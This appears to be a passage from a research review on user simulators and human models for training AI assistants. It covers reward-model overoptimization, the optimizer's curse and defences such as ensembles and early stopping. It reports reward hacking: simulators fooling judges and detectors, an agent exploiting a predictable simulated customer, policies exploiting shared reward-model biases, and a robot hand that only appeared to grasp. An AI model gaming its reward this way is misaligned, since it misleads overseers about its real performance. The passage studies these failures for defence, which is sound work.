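| Agent's success | 86.0 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 67.4 | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Whole index | 62.0 | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Much of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. A τ-bench customer has a detailed brief, so the simulator must give the right order number and make the right requests. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to imitate users rather than follow a brief, packed nearly twice as many names and numbers into each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's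 trouble with complex role-play, not to greater realism. In Suh and colleagues' experiment, the simulator had only a short summary to follow, and a user can wander off the subject of a blog post and still be believable.

The index also compares averages, so a simulator could score well by using the right number of polite phrases overall while behaving almost identically in every conversation. Suh and colleagues think role-players fail as training partners because they are predictable, which exposes the assistant to only a narrow range of situations. They did not test this separately, but if they are right, the index doesn't measure the quality that matters most for training. The index also includes ratings of the agent, which a simulator doesn't need to get right if other models do the judging.

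The people also differ, since WildChat's users had their own goals and the τ-bench participants were paid to follow a script. A model that writes like WildChat's users may therefore not write like the τ-bench participants.

The experiment with live users is the more relevant evidence for training a general chat assistant, because it measured how well training carried over to real people rather than how closely the simulated users resembled them. Its result may not hold for customer service, where a simulated customer who gives the wrong order number can make a competent agent fail and lose reward. In that setting, it may matter more that the simulator follows its instructions than that it sounds natural. Testing this would require training a customer-service agent on both kinds of simulator, which neither group did.

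### Rewarding a simulator for passing as human

Fine-tuning teaches a simulator to reproduce the exact message that a user wrote, although the same person could have written many others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward it for being hard to tell from the user. A language model acting as judge receives a person's earlier messages, the conversation so far and two possible next messages, one real and one generated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems much more likely to be the person's own, to 7, if the generated one does. The simulator's reward is

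(min(s, 5) − 1)/6.

A score of 4, where the judge can't tell, earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. The reward is capped because in early trials the simulator learned to write messages that the judge found more human than real ones, a sign that it was exploiting the judge.

In a test, 360 people saw a real and a generated message and guessed which was the user's. For chats with an AI assistant, they picked the generated message 57 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a simulator that had only been fine-tuned. For discussions on Reddit, the figures were 50 and 41 per cent. The result for chats is slightly above the 50 per cent that a perfect imitation would score, which may mean that some exploitation remains despite the cap.

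In each test, the simulator wrote a single message in reply to a real conversation. As with Centaur, success does not show that the simulator could carry on a whole conversation by itself.

### A simulator that keeps to its task

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, trained UserLM-2.0 on whole conversations. They first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on WildChat users' messages. They then used reinforcement learning, with the simulator itself as the policy and a reward of

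quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message or starts talking like an assistant, and 1 otherwise, so any of these faults cancels the whole reward. Coverage is the share of the user's wishes that come up in the conversation. Termination rewards the simulator for ending the conversation once it has expressed all the wishes, and penalises it for stopping too soon. Naturalness is 1 if a small network trained to detect simulated users classifies the messages as a real person's.

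With a fixed detector, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, so Gul and colleagues retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. Using a language model to judge naturalness produced simulators that were easier to detect than one trained with no reward for naturalness.

In the evaluation, a conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80 per cent of the user's wishes, met the quality standard, ended properly and passed as human with at least one of three detectors.

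| Simulator | Wishes covered | Passed as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| Fine-tuned simulator of Suh and colleagues | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100.0% | 80.2% |

This explains much of the earlier conflict. Prompted models keep to the task but don't sound like users, while the older fine-tuned simulators sound more like users but leave out much of the goal they were given. UserLM-2.0 improves on both. It also reveals its goal at about the same pace as real users and costs about 11 cents per 100 valid conversations, compared with $205 for GPT-5.6-Sol.

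The improvement is smaller than the valid rate suggests. Passing one of three detectors is a lenient test, and the evaluation resembles the reward the simulator was trained on. A stricter detector, trained to recognise each simulator, gave UserLM-2.0's conversations only a 9 per cent chance of being real, on average, down from 25 per cent before reinforcement learning. Real conversations averaged 96 per cent. Complicated requests also remain hard. When UserLM-2.0 had seven separate wishes to express, only 13 per cent of its conversations were valid.

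Gul and colleagues evaluated the simulated conversations, not an assistant trained on them. A simulator that expresses more of the simulated user's wishes should make the judge's scores more meaningful, because an assistant can hardly satisfy a wish that never comes up. A live trial would be needed to show whether people prefer the resulting assistant.

### Adding parts from psychology

Chi, Davies and colleagues (2026) built a simulator that, unlike these, contains a psychological theory. *COGENT* describes a simulated computer user whose structure comes from ACT-R and from Donald Norman's action cycle, an account of how people form an intention, act on it and interpret the result. Separate modules handle what the user notices on the screen, remembers, understands, intends and does. A language model, GPT-5.4, carries out most of the processing in these modules. The simulated user also has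 lasting traits, such as carefulness, and passing states, such as frustration.

This structure lets a researcher change one assumption and trace its effect. In one demonstration, a report was unavailable at first. The simulated user tried again and succeeded when its initial frustration was low, but asked for help after one attempt when it was high. Frustration changed what the user did next, whereas a prompt to act frustrated may change only the wording of a message. An assistant may need practice with such changes in behavior.

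Chi and colleagues tested COGENT on 1,208 recorded actions by people using desktop software. It predicted the exact next action 59.8 per cent of the time from the screen and what had happened so far, compared with 53.7 per cent for the same language model when simply prompted to simulate a user. In a second test, COGENT carried out 43 tasks by itself, and its mix of clicks, typing and other actions was closer to people's than any alternative's.

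COGENT did come closer than the simply prompted model to the order of people's actions, with an average distance of 0.51 compared with 0.61, where 0 is a perfect match. But COGENT calls the language model several times for every action. When the researchers had the prompted model propose five actions and take a majority vote, which used about as many calls, its distance fell to 0.53, not significantly different from COGENT's. Some of the architecture's apparent benefit may therefore come from extra computation.

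Changing individual modules gave little support to the theory behind them. COGENT predicted actions less well when it could not assess the result of its previous action. Limiting its memory to the current step made no detectable difference, and neither did giving it the full screen instead of only what a user would notice. The simulated states were only partly realistic. They rose and fell together much as people's do, but their links to behaviour were weak. People who felt more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, whereas COGENT showed no significant link between the two, and its estimate was in the opposite direction.

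Psychological theory has therefore not yet been shown to produce a better-trained chat assistant. The one simulator that did produce a better assistant in a trial with live people owed its advantage to real users' messages. In the earlier cases, theory helped most when data were scarce, but chat logs are plentiful. It may help more with things the logs reveal little about, such as how a user's patience wears out or what the user will remember next week. Researchers could test this with Suh and colleagues' method by training one assistant on a fine-tuned simulator and another on the same simulator with an explicit model of patience or memory added, then letting people choose between the two assistants.

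## How training exploits errors in a human model, and what limits it

None of the simulated users described so far behaves quite like a person, yet training with one of them produced an assistant that people preferred. An imperfect human model can be good enough if the policy does not come to depend on its errors. Training encourages that dependence by favouring policies that the human model overrates and by leading to situations where nobody has checked the model's predictions.

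### Why the winning policy looks better than it is

Suppose a developer has 100 policies that would all do equally well with people, and scores each of them on a human model. The model's errors raise or lower each score by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The scores are right on average, but the developer picks the highest. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, estimate the expected highest of n such draws as

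(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴,

which is about 2.5 when n is 100. The winner therefore looks about 2.5 units better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It appears even in very small searches. In an example of theirs that *Optimizer's curse*, a reference page, quotes, the best-scoring of just three equal options looks 0.85 units too good.

Policies normally differ in quality as well. Suppose their true values also vary, with a standard deviation of one unit. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest of 100 is about 2.5 × √2 = 3.5 units above average. A policy can come first by being good or by being overrated. Both vary equally here, so each accounts for half of the winner's lead on average, and about 1.8 units are real. In general, the real share of the lead is

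variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

If the errors are typically twice as large as the real differences, only a fifth of the lead is real.

| Policies compared | Winner's overstatement, equal true values | Winner's apparent lead, varying true values | Real part of that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
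| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The real lead also grows with the size of the search, so under these assumptions a longer search increases the disappointment but doesn't produce a worse policy. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for the disappointment by moving each score towards the average, in this case halfway. If all the scores are equally uncertain, this lowers what the developer should expect from the winner but doesn't change which policy wins.

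Reinforcement learning is similar to choosing from a list of finished policies, except that it makes a choice at every update. Each update shifts the policy towards actions that scored well, whether because people would respond well to them or because the human model overrates them.

### Situations that the data do not cover

A new policy also changes what people experience. A human model is built from records of people who were dealing with a different policy, or with none, so it may be accurate on those records but wrong about how people will respond to the new policy. Statisticians call this change in the inputs covariate shift.

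*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a good average fit gives little protection against training that exploits a model's errors. Its example has one quantity to set, which could be the number of reminders an exercise app sends. Suppose runs rise in proportion to reminders up to 99 per cent of the maximum number, then drop to zero because the user gives up on the app. A straight line fitted to data from the whole range is typically off by only 6 per cent of the highest number of runs. But the line keeps rising, so a policy trained on it sends the maximum number of reminders. The line predicts 99.5 per cent of the highest number of runs, but the actual number is zero.

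Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unlikely with a single quantity. But real decisions depend on many features at once, so there are many rare combinations where a model can be wrong without much effect on its average accuracy. To test this, they simulated a programme that assigns refugees to 43 locations, in which no assignment could raise overall employment. They trained a prediction model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used it to assign 1,000 more. Using the type of model and evaluation from a well-known earlier study, they found a predicted gain in employment of about 60 per cent, all of it spurious. The earlier study's way of testing its assignments could therefore show a large gain where none existed, though this doesn't mean the assignments themselves were useless.

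Researchers often score a policy on the same kind of model they used to optimize it. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions. In 53 of them, the researchers had scored the policy this way, and in 35 they had used the very same model.

Simulated users have the same weakness. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuned simulators become distorted and less varied when the assistant's policy changes, and can break down. It suggests telling the simulator about the new assistant, for instance by giving it the assistant's instructions. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tests simulated users of coding agents for this problem. A simulator has to reproduce what the real user wrote to the original agent, and also respond appropriately when a more proactive agent takes its place. Training depends on the second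 ability, but most checks on simulators cover only the first.

### An agent that learned to exploit one simulated customer

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, found that an agent exploited its simulator during training. The agent, which had 32 billion parameters, was trained to handle customers' requests by changing a database, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer. They trained the agent twice, changing only the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. The simulated customer was highly predictable at 0.1, and its replies varied much more at 1.0.

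The agent with the predictable customer earned more reward, and earned it sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. The first agent's score stayed high throughout training when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, but when GPT-4.1 did, its score on the shopping tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.0 held steady or kept improving with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the first.

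The agent kept its score on the benchmark as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, so it had not simply memorised its training tasks. Zeng and colleagues suggest it had learned phrases that drew extra hints or favourable replies from that simulator. This is plausible, but they give no examples from the conversations. They also tested both agents only with language models playing the customer, so the experiment can't show how either would have done with people.

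The main result, a success rate of 79.5 per cent on τ²-Bench, may be inflated because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. Any inflation is probably modest, since the main training used the higher temperature. But the result is not directly comparable with GPT-5's 80.0 per cent, which came from tests with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

### Overoptimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured a similar rise and fall in the judge role years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. They could then use the large model to measure the "true" score at every stage, which would have been too expensive with human judges.

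In one method, the policy writes n replies and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The true score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting one, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises until d reaches α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, βd becomes β log d, but the score still rises and then falls.

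Random errors like those in the example with 100 policies can't explain the fall, because with such errors the true score keeps rising along with the measured one. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer replies were always better in that data, for example, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

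*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, which have no separate reward model. Later work has focused on defences and on the amount of data. *UMM-RM* (2025) proposes merging several specialised parts into a single reward model, because separate models take more computation to train or use.

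Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M behind the reward model and the divergence K that the policy may reach. The gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit. Only more data can help, and only slowly: going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million raises the maximum benefit by a factor of about 1.4. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and it fitted closely. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm of M fitted about as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

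### Explicit equations and fitted networks as targets

A cognitive model with a few parameters has little room for the chance quirks that a neural network picks up in training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' accuracy on new summaries of the kind they had trained on had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they made different choices more than half the time. A policy trained on one such model therefore learns partly from that model's chance quirks.

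Explicit equations also let a developer find some errors before training starts. Anyone reading the notification simulator's equations, for instance, could see that they had no term for irritation. A developer can't check a network's weights this way and has to find such gaps by testing.

A cognitive model's errors are systematic. They reappear whenever someone refits the model, even with more data, so a policy can reliably exploit them. The refugee simulation shows something similar with statistical models. Bastani and colleagues rescored the assignments using models refitted to resampled data. The spurious gain was at least as large as before for a simple regression that could not represent how employment arose, but it shrank for two more flexible methods, in one case almost to nothing. The researchers warn that the methods rank differently under other settings.

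Flexible models can also have stable errors, particularly where data are scarce. Suppose a refugee's chance of finding work depends only on language skills, and nearly everyone in the records went to city B. The records can't show whether language skills matter everywhere or only in B. A standard technique for keeping estimates stable attributes part of the effect to each explanation, so the model wrongly predicts that language skills help more in B than in A. The policy then sends the good speakers to B and the others to A, and the model predicts a benefit that doesn't exist. With enough data from A, this error would disappear.

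Systematic errors can do serious harm, as the choice-steering cross-test showed. A fitted network is probably better to train against when the developer has plenty of data from situations like those the policy will create. With little data, an explicit model is safer if the developer can identify what it leaves out and keep the policy from exploiting those omissions.

### Several models at once

If human models make different mistakes, a policy that exploits one will gain little from the others. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the remaining error when J judges are averaged and their errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ:

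σ²[1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J].

Averaging five judges cuts the variance to a fifth if their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent judges would, and even a thousand reduce it no more than two independent judges would.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of five reward models were better training targets than single ones, especially when the models had been pretrained separately. But all five often shared a fault, which policies learned to exploit. Summaries became too short when policies were rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when they were rewarded for general quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the combined judgement of several models first improved at school mathematics and then got worse, while its reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits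 of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the models in a group share a bias, adding more models with that bias leads to the policy that suits it.

Disagreement between the models is a useful warning of separate errors, but it can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every judge overrates long replies by the same amount. Their scores would then be the same as if long replies really were that much better, so no analysis of the scores could tell the two cases apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general and conclude that detecting a shared error requires outside information or further assumptions. The same limit applies to simulated partners, which is why the Robust Evaluation Matrix did not detect the timing error common to all its student models.

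### Random parameters and varied users

Another safeguard is to simulate a new person with random parameters for each session, as in the persuasion games described earlier. The temperature experiment in *LOGIGEN* is the most direct evidence that variety helps, though it varied the simulator's wording rather than the parameters of a theory.

Randomizing a model's parameters can't add behaviour that the model lacks at every setting. For example, none of a thousand randomly drawn Q-learners can recognize patterns of rewards. The choice of what to vary therefore matters as much as the amount of variation. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator with 9 billion parameters, trained to show 13 realistic patterns of user behaviour. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine other simulated users. However, all nine were language models, and they may share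 behaviours that people lack.

Making the simulated users more difficult is not enough by itself. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared agents trained with ideal users and agents trained with weaker ones. In one set of tests, the agents trained with weak users did no better with weak users than the other agents did. Their performance dropped less when the user became weak, but only because they had done worse with ideal users.

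### Limits on drift and early stopping

Developers of chat assistants often subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes

average reward − λ × KL(new policy, starting policy).

A larger λ keeps the policy closer to its starting behaviour, and so to the situations in the human model's data. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted only as early stopping in their experiments. At any given distance from the starting policy, the true score was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining the penalty with a group of reward models gave better results than combining it with a single model.

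The penalty measures how much behaviour has changed, regardless of whether the change is good, so it also holds back real improvements. It can miss harmful changes, because a small change may exploit an error in the human model without moving the policy far. It also requires a starting policy worth staying close to. The bargaining agent and the notification policy began by acting at random, so a penalty on drift would only have preserved their early mistakes.

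Developers can also keep a second human model out of training and stop when the policy's score on it begins to fall. In *LOGIGEN*, using GPT-4.1 this way would have stopped training on the shopping tasks at around step 650, while results with the training simulator showed no problem. The second model has to be a different kind of model from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining overrated the replies that the others scored highest, and Bastani and colleagues prove that two models fitted to separate data can share a bias. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 come from different companies, but if both simulate customers who are too polite and forthcoming, stopping early won't correct that error.

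Stopping training at the best score is also a form of selection. A developer who compares 20 versions of a policy on the held-out model and keeps the one with the highest score will overstate its quality, for the same reason as with the 100 policies. The final score should come from a model that wasn't used to choose the version, or from people.

### Checks with people

Data from real people can reveal an error that all the models share, and sometimes existing records are enough. If an exercise app sent its past reminders at random, a developer can look at the occasions when the app happened to do what the new policy would have done. Weighting each of those outcomes by one over the probability of the match gives an estimate of the new policy's results that is right on average and uses no human model. But matches become rare as the number of decisions grows. If a policy makes ten yes-or-no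 decisions in a row and the original decisions were made by coin toss, only one record in 1,024 matches completely. In Bastani and colleagues' refugee simulation, the estimates varied too much to be useful.

Live trials avoid this problem and can supply new data for refitting the human model, as in the redistribution study. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total drift into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final true score by βd log k. They assume that α and β stay the same from round to round, but did not test this. Refitting reduces errors in unfamiliar situations, but not the overstatement caused by selection.

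Reliably detecting a rise in an agent's success rate from 70 to 73 per cent takes about 3,500 conversations with each version, so small regular checks are better at catching a collapse than a slow decline. Human ratings also contain errors. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in a single measure of quality looks the same as an error shared by all the judges. They recommend using two measures that work differently, such as an exact test of the result alone and a held-out judge.

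A trial with people can also measure the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. People approved of what they saw, so more of the same feedback would not have exposed the error. A trial can also come too early, as a test during Atkinson's vocabulary lessons would have.
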